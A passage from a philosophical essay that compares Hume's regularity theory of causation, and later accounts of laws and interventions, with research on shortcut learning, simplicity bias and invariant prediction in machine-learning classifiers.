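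Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the questions with answer tags were factual. On the harder mathematics problems, the tags raised searching by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, 12.1 points at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and not at all at 70%. Hume thought that habit "must arrive at its perfection by degrees", so he would predict some effect at 70%, though a weaker one than at 80%. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the sudden drop might not appear if they repeated the runs.

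Hume's psychology predicts which habits will form, and it seems to give too much weight to frequency. This is not a problem for his test, which detects a habit by removing the cue, whatever produced the habit.

### Checking the suspects in a text classifier

Yang and colleagues planted their cues, so they knew what to vary. Someone who inherits a large data set usually does not know. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate much of the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. One of their tasks is language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their procedure has four main steps:

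1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, for example according to whether the second sentence contains a negative word.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part. For language inference, this and the removal of duplicates and faulty programs reduced 625 proposals to ten.
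3. A language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the relation between the sentences does not change. Another language model checks the result.
4. The researchers compare the classifier's output before and after the rewriting.

The test was applied to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. When the sentences shared more than two words, for example, removing the overlap lowered the probability of the answer "implies" by 15 points on average. Three patterns spuriously correlated with contradiction had become shortcuts in BERT but not in RoBERTa.

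The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test on both classifiers. It combined a word such as "always" in the first sentence with a word such as "never" in the second. But only 1% of the contradictions contained it, and removing it lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed. The test may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

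Film reviews gave a different result. Words such as "excellent" were associated with positive reviews, but rewriting the reviews without them barely changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 word patterns tested on two collections passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express what the task measures. The result also resembles the problem with the cow's head in the last section. A classifier can do without any particular word of praise if the review praises the film in some other way, so every such word fails when tested alone.

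A pattern can also pass the test without being a shortcut. When the task was to identify toxic online comments, all ten patterns affected both classifiers. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 48 points, and removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" lowered it by about 66. Most people would say that insults are part of what makes a comment toxic and that mentioning someone's race is not. The test shows that the classifiers depend on both, but deciding which of these is a shortcut requires a judgement about what makes a comment toxic.

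Rewriting a text also makes it hard to change only one thing. Ravuru and Srivastava found that 94 of the 100 rewritten examples they checked kept the correct label, but when a text contained several patterns, the rewriting usually removed them together. This creates a small conjunction within the experiment, because a pattern with no effect will seem to matter if it always disappears along with one that has an effect. Interjections appeared to influence BERT's judgement of toxicity when they were removed with other patterns, but not clearly when they were removed alone. They may have an effect only in combination with other patterns, or no effect at all.

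### Features that a model has learned but does not use

Removing a circumstance shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether the model has also learned the intended feature. Research on Waterbirds, the test set of land birds and water birds from the discussion of common causes, made this distinction important.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues created Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds of land and water. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background, the same proportion as in the cow table. Sagawa and colleagues divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Instead of the average loss over all images, they trained the network to reduce the loss of whichever group had the highest:

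max over groups g of R_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and R_g(θ) for its average loss on group g. The grass rule from the cow table gets every cow on sand wrong, so it gets close to the worst possible score by this standard. In this kind of training, as in Hume's test, a large number of ordinary cases cannot outweigh the exceptions.

At first the new objective made little difference, because large networks can memorise the exceptions. Once the loss is almost zero in every group, there is almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues also had to regularise the network more strongly, for instance by increasing the penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the worst group then improved by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks, and average accuracy remained high.

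Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that a network can fail in this way even when ordinary training has taught it what the birds look like. A network computes features of an image in a series of layers, and its last layer combines those features into a label. Kirichenko and her colleagues left the earlier layers as they were and retrained only the last one on a small set of images in which bird and background were balanced. This matched or outperformed methods that required much more computation. Since the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have contained enough information about the bird. The original last layer had given the background too much weight.

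This is not true of every task. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of BERT, balancing the data with patterns they had discovered automatically. On the toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly better than the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups. On language inference, the method did not help. Retraining more of the network there, with less weight on examples that the patterns alone could classify, raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap.

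A network that has learned the bird's shape but labels the picture by its background is a little like Hume's man in the iron cage, who knows that he is safe and still trembles. In both cases the relevant information is present, but something else determines the reaction. The man, however, makes two conflicting judgements, and can tell us that he is safe while he trembles. The network gives only one label, and the information in its earlier layers is not a second judgement. The man can also correct his judgement by reflection, though he goes on trembling. Engineers have to correct the network by retraining it on balanced data, which may be more effective because it changes how the network responds.

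### Averaging over the circumstance

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it. Matton and colleagues propose a method that works at the time of use. The user names a shortcut and its possible values, and an editing program makes one version of the text for each value. The model answers every version, and the method takes a weighted average:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the text x with the shortcut set to the value s, M(xₛ) is the probability the model gives for that version, and the weights wₛ(x) add up to 1. If the weights do not depend on the shortcut's original value, the result does not either.

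In one experiment, Matton and colleagues trained six models to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. Each text ended with the user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that the user was unsure. The user's opinion was closely correlated with correctness in the training data, and the researchers reversed this correlation in the test.

The test measured how often a model gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The trained models did so 6.2% of the time. Averaging over the three opinions with a method that chooses between two sets of weights raised this to 72.5%. The same models without the special training did so 11.3% of the time, so they already relied heavily on the user's opinion. Averaging raised their rate to 60.9%.

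The method removes the influence of the opinion, but it does not always determine how confident the model should be afterwards. The best weight for each opinion is the probability that it would accompany such a solution in the training data. Matton and colleagues show that, in general, nobody can work out these weights from the trained model and unlabelled test data.

A simple case with two opinions illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a model gives a solution a 90% chance of being correct when the user approves of it and a 50% chance when the user doubts it. These are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Suppose also that the opinion depends only on whether the solution is correct, and consider two sets of training data that could have produced such a model:

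- Users approved of 90% of the correct solutions and 50% of the incorrect ones. Approval then multiplies the odds by 90/50, or 1.8, and doubt multiplies them by 10/50, or 0.2. Dividing out either factor gives odds of 5 to 1, so without the opinion the solution has an 83% chance of being correct.
- Users approved of 50% of the correct solutions and 10% of the incorrect ones. Approval now multiplies the odds by 5 and doubt by 50/90, or about 0.56. Dividing out either factor gives odds of 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance.

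The model gives the same two answers in both cases, so we cannot find out by varying the opinion whether 83% or 64% is right. We would need to know how often users approved of correct and incorrect solutions in training.

This does not matter if a teacher only needs to rank the solutions. Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, any fixed set of weights, such as equal ones, puts the solutions in the same order as the best weights would. A teacher can use that order to decide which solutions to check first, but cannot rely on the probabilities to accept every solution with at least an 80% chance of being correct. The theory also assumes that every opinion occurs with both correct and incorrect solutions somewhere in training, so it does not cover training data without counterexamples.

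### Naming the circumstance

All these methods need a person or program to name the circumstance before varying it. Yang and colleagues wrote the cues themselves, Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of every bird, and Matton and colleagues assume that the user already knows the shortcut and its possible values. Hume saw this difficulty in his own rules, writing that new experiments demand "the utmost sagacity to choose the right way among so many". The survey of detection methods likewise finds that tests based on changing the input generally need an expert to decide what to change.

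Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model for part of this work, but their procedure can only find patterns that a short program can recognise in a text. They acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. What a method finds also depends on the form of the patterns it looks for. A simpler method that looked for single words in the toxic comments found only insults. The language model's more complex patterns included terms for six of the eight demographic groups marked in the data, but not for men or women.

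An empty result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a collection of answer pairs for patterns that went with the preferred answer in each pair. In one part of the collection, none of their 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. They could not tell whether the answers contained no such pattern or only patterns that their programs could not express.

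The number of comparisons is another practical obstacle. The language inference data still had 172 distinct candidates before the final statistical selection. Removing each one separately would take 172 comparisons, but could miss patterns that have the same effect when either is removed and the other remains, like coffee and nerves on the day of an examination. Testing every pair would take 14,706 more comparisons, and testing larger combinations would take many more.

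A defender of Hume can fairly reply that no theory of causation lists every possible cause, and that we can apply his test to any possible cause that somebody names. But a model may depend on features that nobody has thought to vary, like the cows' ear tags in the last section.

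## The case for laws: simplicity, strength and necessary connection

Some circumstances cannot be varied to test whether they are causes. Day has followed night throughout recorded history, for example, and nobody can cancel a night to see whether the next day still arrives. Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of Hume's generation, used this pattern in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788) to attack a definition he said Hume had invented, on which a cause is only a circumstance that its effect constantly follows. Reid argued that if this definition is right, night is the cause of day and day is the cause of night, since no two things have followed each other more constantly.

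Night seems to meet every condition in Hume's first definition of a cause of day. It comes before day and borders on it, and day has followed every night so far. Hume's test cannot rule out night as the cause either, because that would take a day with no night before it.

Many philosophers have concluded that constancy is not enough for causation, and that a cause and its effect must also fall under a law of nature. *The regularity view of laws* (2002) treats this as a repair that Hume's followers can accept, since causation is still a kind of regularity, but only regularities that are laws count as causal. How well the repair works depends on the account of laws that comes with it.

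### Night, day and unconditional sequence

John Stuart Mill, an English philosopher who agreed with Hume that causes are regular antecedents, answered Reid in 1843. He granted that night has always come before day, but argued that day follows only if the sun rises. Night would continue if the sun stopped rising, and there would be day without a night before it if the sun stayed above the horizon. Mill held that an effect follows its cause unconditionally, meaning that it would follow whatever else happened, as long as the laws of nature stayed the same.

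Reid could ask how experience teaches us that day depends on the sun and not on night, when we have never experienced a day without a night. Mill replied that we see the sun's effect separately, because the light comes and goes with the sun at every clear sunrise and sunset. This is a good reply, but it relies on evidence that a learner would not have if its only data were the sequence "night, day, night, day".

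Mill also worked out how far to trust a pattern that results from an arrangement of causes. In the chapter *Of The Extension Of Derivative Laws To Adjacent Cases*, he says that night and day alternate because a single sun shines on a turning, opaque planet. If a second sun appeared or the planet stopped turning, the alternation would end, although no law of nature had changed. We should therefore extend such patterns only to cases close to those we have observed. Someone who lives within earshot of Niagara Falls but has never seen them might expect the noise to last for ever, while someone who knows that the water is wearing away the rock expects the noise to stop eventually.

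Mill thought it riskier to extend a pattern to new places than to later times. A cause that has lasted for centuries will probably last until tomorrow, but its presence in one place does not guarantee its presence in another. A model that learned to recognize cows by the grass around them on one Alpine farm should therefore still work there next week, since the farmer, the herd and the meadow will probably be the same. But it may fail on the coast. Engineers would call this a distribution shift. On Mill's account, it does damage because the pattern depended on an arrangement of causes that has changed.

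### True generalisations that are not laws

Mill's definition relies on the idea of a law, because what would happen in circumstances that never arise depends on what the laws are. A law cannot simply be a generalisation without exceptions. Philosophers often make this point with a pair of examples:

- No solid sphere of gold is more than a mile across.
- No solid sphere of uranium-235 is more than a mile across.

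Both generalisations are presumably true of every place and time. But the one about gold is true only because neither people nor nature has gathered that much gold together. A bare sphere of uranium-235, by contrast, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction once it is about 17 centimetres across, so a much larger one would blow itself apart long before anyone finished building it.

Neither case has exceptions, so Hume's test cannot distinguish them. *The regularity view of laws* uses "accidentally true" for generalisations, like the one about gold, that are true but do not express laws. Another example is the pattern in the imaginary world where every cow that ever lives happens to stand on grass. Hume had to call that pattern causal or say nothing about it, whereas a defender of laws hopes to be able to call it accidental.

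### The best system

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) traces one account of laws from Mill through Frank Ramsey (1928) to David Lewis (1973). Ramsey thought that "even if we knew everything" we would still want to organise our knowledge as a deductive system, in which a few axioms imply many other truths. A system is simpler, other things being equal, when it has fewer axioms, and stronger when it implies more truths. These virtues compete, since a single easy axiom implies very little about the world, while a system with a separate axiom for every fact covers all the facts without organising them.

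For Lewis, a generalisation is a law if it is an axiom or theorem of the true system that best balances simplicity and strength. If several systems tie for best, only the generalisations they share count as laws.

This separates the two spheres. The limit on uranium follows from nuclear physics, which the system needs anyway to describe stars, reactors and radioactive rocks. The limit on gold would need its own axiom, which would add only that one fact. The same would be true of "Every cow stands on grass", even in a world where it had no exceptions. A follower of Hume can therefore call an exceptionless pattern accidental without believing in hidden powers, because the difference between a law and an accident depends on how the pattern fits with all the other facts.

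The account handles the lightning flash and the thunder less well, because the laws of electricity and heat may well imply that thunder follows such a flash. A law can thus connect two effects of a common cause, so laws alone are not enough to separate causes from effects.

Critics also doubt that the balance between simplicity and strength is a fact about the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the regularities exist whether or not anyone knows of them, but which of them are laws may depend partly on how we like to organise our knowledge. Lewis later hoped that one system was so far ahead of its rivals that it would be the best by any reasonable standard. Physics gives this hope some support, but nothing guarantees that such a system exists.

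Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. Lewis pointed out that one could invent a word, "F", for exactly those things that exist in a world like ours in every detail. "Everything is F" would be a very short axiom that implied every truth. He ruled this out by requiring the axioms to mention only natural properties, such as mass and charge, which mark real similarities between things. It is notoriously hard to say what makes a property natural, and Lewis was willing to treat the idea as basic. Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction raises a similar problem.

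### Laws as connections between properties

Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley, in separate papers of 1977, and David Armstrong, in a book of 1983, argued that a law is something more than a pattern. On their view, it is a real relation between properties. If F is the property of being a large sphere of uranium-235 and G the property of undergoing a chain reaction, the law is

N(F, G)

which says that being F necessitates being G. This implies that every F is G, but the reverse does not hold. Every gold sphere is less than a mile across, yet being gold does not necessitate being small. The relation need not hold in every possible world, either. Armstrong thought that the laws could have been different.

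Armstrong objected that laws in Lewis's sense could not explain anything. If a law is part of a summary of everything that happens, then each explosion helps to make the law true, so the law cannot explain the explosion. Lewis's defenders answer that scientists explain an event by showing how it fits a pattern that covers many others, and that a summary can do this. I think they are right about much scientific practice, but their answer does not address Armstrong's question of why there is a pattern at all.

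Tooley's example is harder for Lewis. Imagine a world with ten kinds of particle, which makes 55 possible pairings, counting pairs of the same kind. Physicists have studied 54 of them and found that each follows its own law, unrelated to the others. Particles of the last pairing never meet. It is natural to think that some law determines what would happen if they did. But since nothing ever happens between them, no summary of events can contain that law, and a follower of Lewis has to say that it doesn't exist.

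The relation N has problems of its own. Bas van Fraassen asked in 1989 how we could identify it, and why its holding between two properties should guarantee anything about the things that have them. Lewis had similarly objected that calling a relation "necessitation" does not give it the power to necessitate. Armstrong answered that we experience the relation in single cases of causation, such as when we feel something press against the body. Hume would have replied that we feel only the pressure and what comes after it.

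### The shortest description of a thousand photographs

Lewis's balance has a close relative in the theory of data compression, which makes it possible to try the idea on the cows and camels. Suppose two people have the same photographs, and one must send the other the labels in as few bits (yes-or-no answers) as possible. The sender can transmit a rule and then list the images that break it. With N images and k exceptions, the cost is

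bits for the rule + log₂ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of N. Both people are assumed to know k; sending it would add the same few bits to either rule. Let the grass rule cost 20 bits and the animal rule, which has to describe horns, humps and hides, cost 200. These figures are invented, and the animal rule has no exceptions.

| Images | Exceptions to the grass rule | Cost using grass | Cost using the animal | Shorter |
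|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | about 302 | 200 | Animal |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 98 | 200 | Grass |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 200 | Grass |
| 500 | 25 | about 160 | 200 | Grass |

With 1,000 images, the grass rule gives the shorter message until there are 28 exceptions. Under Hume's test, one exception would have been enough to rule out grass. The first and last rows both have 5% exceptions, but the last has too few images for the bits saved on exceptions to outweigh the extra bits needed to describe the animal. More data from the same source would help in that case. It would never help if the grass rule had no exceptions, because the rule's message would stay at 20 bits however many images were added.

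Lewis need not call the grass rule a law whenever it gives the shorter message. His systems have to be true, so a rule with exceptions is a candidate only if the exceptions are listed with it. More importantly, his best system covers the whole world, not just a collection of photographs. Such a system needs an account of cattle anyway, to deal with milk, calves, fossils and DNA, and once it has one, recognising a cow adds very little to the system. The grass rule would need a list of every barn, lorry and beach where a cow has stood.

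Lewis's account can therefore be right about laws but of little use to a learner with a thousand photographs. The best summary of those photographs may rely on a pattern involving grass that is not part of the best summary of the world.

### Do networks prefer simple features?

Training a neural network often favours simple patterns, much as a search for the shortest message does. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed how strong it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Each of their images had either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. A network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. But when the digits were available too, all four kinds of network they tried relied only on the digits. Shuffling the vehicles among the images did not change the networks' answers.

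In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features always did. Shah and colleagues measured complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. The networks could learn the complex features perfectly when the simple one was missing. When it was present, they used only that one and scored about 95% on new examples. Their accuracy on the training examples was above 98%, so they had apparently kept the simple rule and memorised most of the exceptions, which corresponds to keeping the grass rule and listing the cows on sand in the coding example.

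Shah and colleagues only conjectured that such extreme bias was common outside their artificial data sets, and later research gives a more mixed picture. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a network's preference should change with the amount of data. For a model p and N training examples, the cost that matters is

L(p) + N · D(p)

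where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) the average number of extra bits it needs per label, compared with the best possible predictor. The description counts once and the extra bits count again for every example, so a complex but accurate model eventually beats a simple but inaccurate one.

They tested this by training networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. A digit's shape determined the right answer, while its colour was correlated with the answer to a degree that varied between environments (data sources with different mixes of cases). In one set-up, networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had more. Across all versions of the experiment, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually.

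More data could also do harm. In a second set-up, each image carried a small watermark from a set specific to its environment. Memorising the watermarks was difficult, but it allowed better predictions than shape alone. With a moderate amount of data, a preference for simplicity kept the networks relying on shape. With more data, they used the watermarks, a complicated shortcut that would not help in a new environment.

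This is good evidence that the trade-off in the coding example affects real networks, but weaker evidence about simplicity in Lewis's sense. Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) from how quickly a network learned each feature when no other feature was informative, so a "simple" feature is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. They accept that L(p) depends on what is already built into the learner, much as the simplicity of Lewis's axioms depends on the vocabulary used to state them.

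Marty and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on varied data needs fewer new bits to describe a robust feature. If such training reduced the animal rule from 200 bits to 15, that rule would beat the grass rule even in a collection with no exceptions. The model would then be drawing on its earlier data as well as the thousand photographs.

Engineers can also alter the bias directly. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, build on findings that trace it to ReLUs, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used a program to learn replacements for particular tasks. For image classification, the best replacements were nearly identical to the standard components. For several other kinds of task, including cases of shortcut learning, components that favoured more complex functions did better.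 *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the role of the bias differs even among image tasks, and that earlier ways of measuring it depended on carefully controlled data sets.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the stacked pictures and trained networks in successive rounds, with a method meant to make later networks learn different features. The middle layers of the later networks contained considerably more information about the vehicles, so changing the training procedure could get networks to learn the neglected feature. The approach worked less well on language models, where several ways of encouraging variety did no better than combining models trained from different random starting points.

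The bias persists in newer designs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research on Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the networks failed to learn. Because the tasks were artificial logical puzzles, the research shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

### What necessity could add for a learner

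A supporter of Armstrong might say that all this comes from treating laws as summaries. If anatomy is really connected with being a cow and grass is not, perhaps a learner should look for the connection instead of the shortest description.

But the necessary connection leaves no separate trace in the data. Suppose two worlds produce the same thousand labelled photographs, and a necessary connection lies behind the pattern in only one of them. A network that starts from the same weights and receives the same examples in the same order will end up with the same weights in both. Reid made the general point in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788), where he wrote that "experience is perfectly silent" about what must necessarily be. He concluded that we do not learn from experience that every change must have a cause, and that this is a first principle every adult accepts.

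Engineers could try to follow Reid and build into a learner the principle that every change has a cause. But that principle does not identify the cause. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, a learner built to assume a necessary connection can link the label to the landscape as easily as to the animal.

Armstrong thought that necessity at least gives us a reason to expect a pattern to continue. He argued that an unbroken regularity would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing lay behind it, so we should infer a law, which implies that future cases will be the same. Critics reply that a connection that held only until today would explain the same observations. This objection is especially serious in machine learning, because patterns often hold in one hospital or on one farm and nowhere else. Many of these patterns have a real cause, such as the way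 people keep cattle.

Tooley's particles suggest a more modest use for the idea. A collection of photographs may contain no cow on sand, just as the last two kinds of particle in his world never meet, but there is still a right answer about what such an animal would be. Designers who remember this will not mistake the best summary of their photographs for the whole truth about cows. A follower of Lewis can give them the same warning, because the world contains many biological facts that the photographs leave out.

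Designers who know the relevant biology can use it to crop out the landscape or add pictures of cows on sand. Either change gives the network information that the original photographs lacked, and has the same effect whether the designers think of laws as summaries or as connections between properties.

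## The case for causal structure: common causes, interventions and invariance

A cock crows shortly before sunrise every morning, but nobody thinks the crowing causes the sunrise. Hume's test rules it out, because the sun still rises after the cock has died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this example with a harder problem that did much to make regularity theories of causation unpopular. Two effects of a common cause can occur together without exception, and as a matter of law, although neither causes the other.

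A fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and can also bring on a storm. Suppose the pressure in a certain harbour falls on 20% of days, the needle falls on exactly those days, and a storm always follows. As with the flash and the thunder, neither Hume's test nor an appeal to laws can rule out the needle as a cause of the storms.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the philosopher James Woodward and the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf have each developed a version of the view that a pattern is trustworthy when it reflects a causal relation that survives interventions. The link between a barometer's needle and a storm does not survive interventions on the needle.

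### Seeing the needle and setting it

A sailor who sees the needle fall should expect a storm, but a sailor who pushes the needle down with a finger should not. Pearl marks the difference with the word "do":

P(storm | needle low) = 1

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2

The upper line gives the share of stormy days among days when the needle fell by itself. The lower line gives the share of stormy days if someone pushed the needle down regardless of the weather, which is the same as the share of stormy days overall.

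To calculate such figures, Pearl and others use structural equations. Each variable receives its value from its direct causes, or "parents", and some random noise:

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, noise)

The arrow means that the right side determines the left side and not the reverse. In the harbour, the pressure determines the needle's reading and, separately, the storm. Arjovsky and colleagues define an intervention as replacing one or more of these equations and leaving the others alone. Holding the needle down with a finger replaces its equation with "needle ← low". The storm's equation still contains only the pressure, so the chance of a storm does not change.

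Woodward also requires that an intervention on one thing have no effect on another except through the first. Giving the student with the shaking hands coffee along with bad news about an exam would be a poor test of whether coffee causes the shaking, because the news alone could cause it.

Interventions also help in the imaginary world where every cow happens to stand on grass. A follower of Woodward would tell its inhabitants to lead a cow off the grass and look. Hume's test requires a counterexample, and this creates one where none existed before.

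### How regularity theorists answer the problem of common causes

Some philosophers still hope to exclude joint effects without relying on interventions. They start from J. L. Mackie's theory of 1965 and 1974, on which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, though other sets may suffice too. A short circuit can cause a house fire when there is oxygen and no sprinkler, even though an arsonist with petrol could have burnt down the same house.

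Mackie saw that his theory failed for common causes. In an example adapted from Bertrand Russell, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London go home a moment later. Suppose that the hooters also sound during tests, and that the Londoners also leave during fire drills:

Hooters sound ↔ five o'clock or a test

Londoners leave ↔ five o'clock or a drill

Suppose hooters in Manchester sound only at five o'clock or during a test, and workers in London leave at five. If the hooters sound and there is no test, it must be five o'clock, so the Londoners leave. The hooters sounding without a test is therefore sufficient for the Londoners' leaving, and by Mackie's theory, the hooters are a cause. Mackie replied that silencing the hooters would not keep anyone at work in London. He was right, but his reply uses the idea of an intervention, which he borrows from outside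 the theory.

Michael Baumgartner (2013), building on work by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May, found a way to remove the hooters by looking only at what actually happens. The theory so far allows this regularity:

Londoners leave ↔ (hooters and no test) or five o'clock or a drill

Baumgartner requires that such a list contain nothing superfluous. "Hooters and no test" is superfluous because, without it, the list still covers every case in which the Londoners leave. "Five o'clock" is needed because a test in Manchester may take place at exactly five on a day without a drill. If "five o'clock" were deleted, neither remaining item would be true on that occasion, although the Londoners still leave.

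This works only if each effect has at least two alternative causes. If nothing but five o'clock ever made the hooters sound, "hooters or a drill" would cover the same cases as "five o'clock or a drill", and there would be no reason to prefer the clock to the hooters as the cause. The same difficulty arises with the needle in the harbour. Baumgartner would look for another cause of its movement, which could be a push from a sailor's finger. He would then rely on the same event as the interventionist, but he needs the push to actually happen somewhere, at some time.

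In *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2024) accept that effects in our world probably have alternative causes, but they want a theory that also works where an event has only one cause. They suggest that the order of events in time could settle the direction of causation in such cases. In a second paper that year, they gave up trying to define causation entirely in terms of non-causal facts, because they had found a problem that affected both Baumgartner's theory and their own. They now take the direction of each law-like connection as given. To work out what follows from the hooters sounding, they first delete the rule that connects the hooters to the time, so that nobody can reason back from the noise to five o'clock and forward again to London.

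This is close to replacing a structural equation, although Andreas and Günther set variables only to the values they actually had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in January 2026, describes the position as a dilemma in which a theory of this kind can either do without causal ideas or handle the standard examples, but not both. So for now, regularity theorists can deal with common causes if the cases vary enough or if they start with some causal information.

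### Invariant causal prediction

Someone who receives a finished data set cannot push any needles. But data often come from several hospitals, countries or years, and something may have changed the variables from one to the next. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such differences in place of planned experiments. They start from the fact that if we know all the direct causes of a target Y, the distribution of Y given those causes is the same in every environment, so long as nothing has interfered with Y itself. Their method searches for sets of variables with this property:

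1. Take every possible set of the candidate variables, including the empty set, and use it to predict Y.
2. Reject the set if the best coefficients, or the size of the errors, differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every set that survives.

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, in each case by simple addition of noise with variance 1. Two environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other. With unlimited data, the four possible sets give these results:

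| Variables used | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Error variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2, then 5 | Reject |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 in both | Keep |
| X₂ | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.67, then 0.83 | Reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 in both | Keep |

The set with both variables is accepted even though X₂ is an effect of Y, because nothing has disturbed the way X₂ arises. Only X₁ belongs to both accepted sets, so the method correctly returns X₁.

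Peters and colleagues prove that, at a 5% significance level, there is at least a 95% chance that all the variables the method reports are direct causes. But the method often reports few variables. With a single environment it reports none, since every pattern is trivially the same across one environment. Adding an environment can enlarge the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it.

In one example, biologists switched off genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis took account of a second gene, YPL273W. This makes YPL273W a plausible cause, though the method would report it only if every set that passed the test included it.

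Researchers do not need to know what changed between the environments, as long as they know that nothing changed Y directly. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no unrecorded variable influences both Y and the candidate causes. The number of sets of candidates to test doubles with each new variable, so twenty candidates give more than a million sets. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel could plausibly cause something to be a cow.

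### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to find invariant relations in such data. They objected to the usual practice of shuffling together examples from different sources, because shuffling destroys the evidence about which patterns vary between sources. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow.

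Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns an image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

A representation that includes grass should fail this condition, because the best weight for grass depends on the country. Since the condition is hard to impose exactly, they replaced it with a penalty:

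Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error with respect to w is not zero there, and a penalty is added. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

Their linear example is like the one above, except that the noise in Y also changes. X₁ has variance s, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever s is. The coefficient for X₂ alone is its covariance with Y divided by its own variance, which is 2s/(2s + 1).

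| Predict Y from | Coefficients, s = 1 | Error | Coefficients, s = 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂ | 2/3 | 0.67 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 0.8 |

In both environments, the effect X₂ predicts Y with a lower average squared error than the cause X₁ does, so ordinary training favors using it. On equal amounts of data from the two environments, the best rule is (2/7)X₁ + (5/7)X₂. But if someone then sets X₂ to 10 in an environment with s = 1, Y does not change, while the prediction moves by about 7 and the average squared error rises to about 52.5. The rule that uses X₁ alone still has an error of 1.

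The penalty finds that rule. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the slope is zero in a given environment when

s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

One environment allows many solutions, including the coefficients 1/2 and 1/2 that are best at s = 1. With two different values of s, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b is 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The error term is smaller when a is 1. The earlier method's test would reject the true cause in this example, because the errors from X₁ have a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

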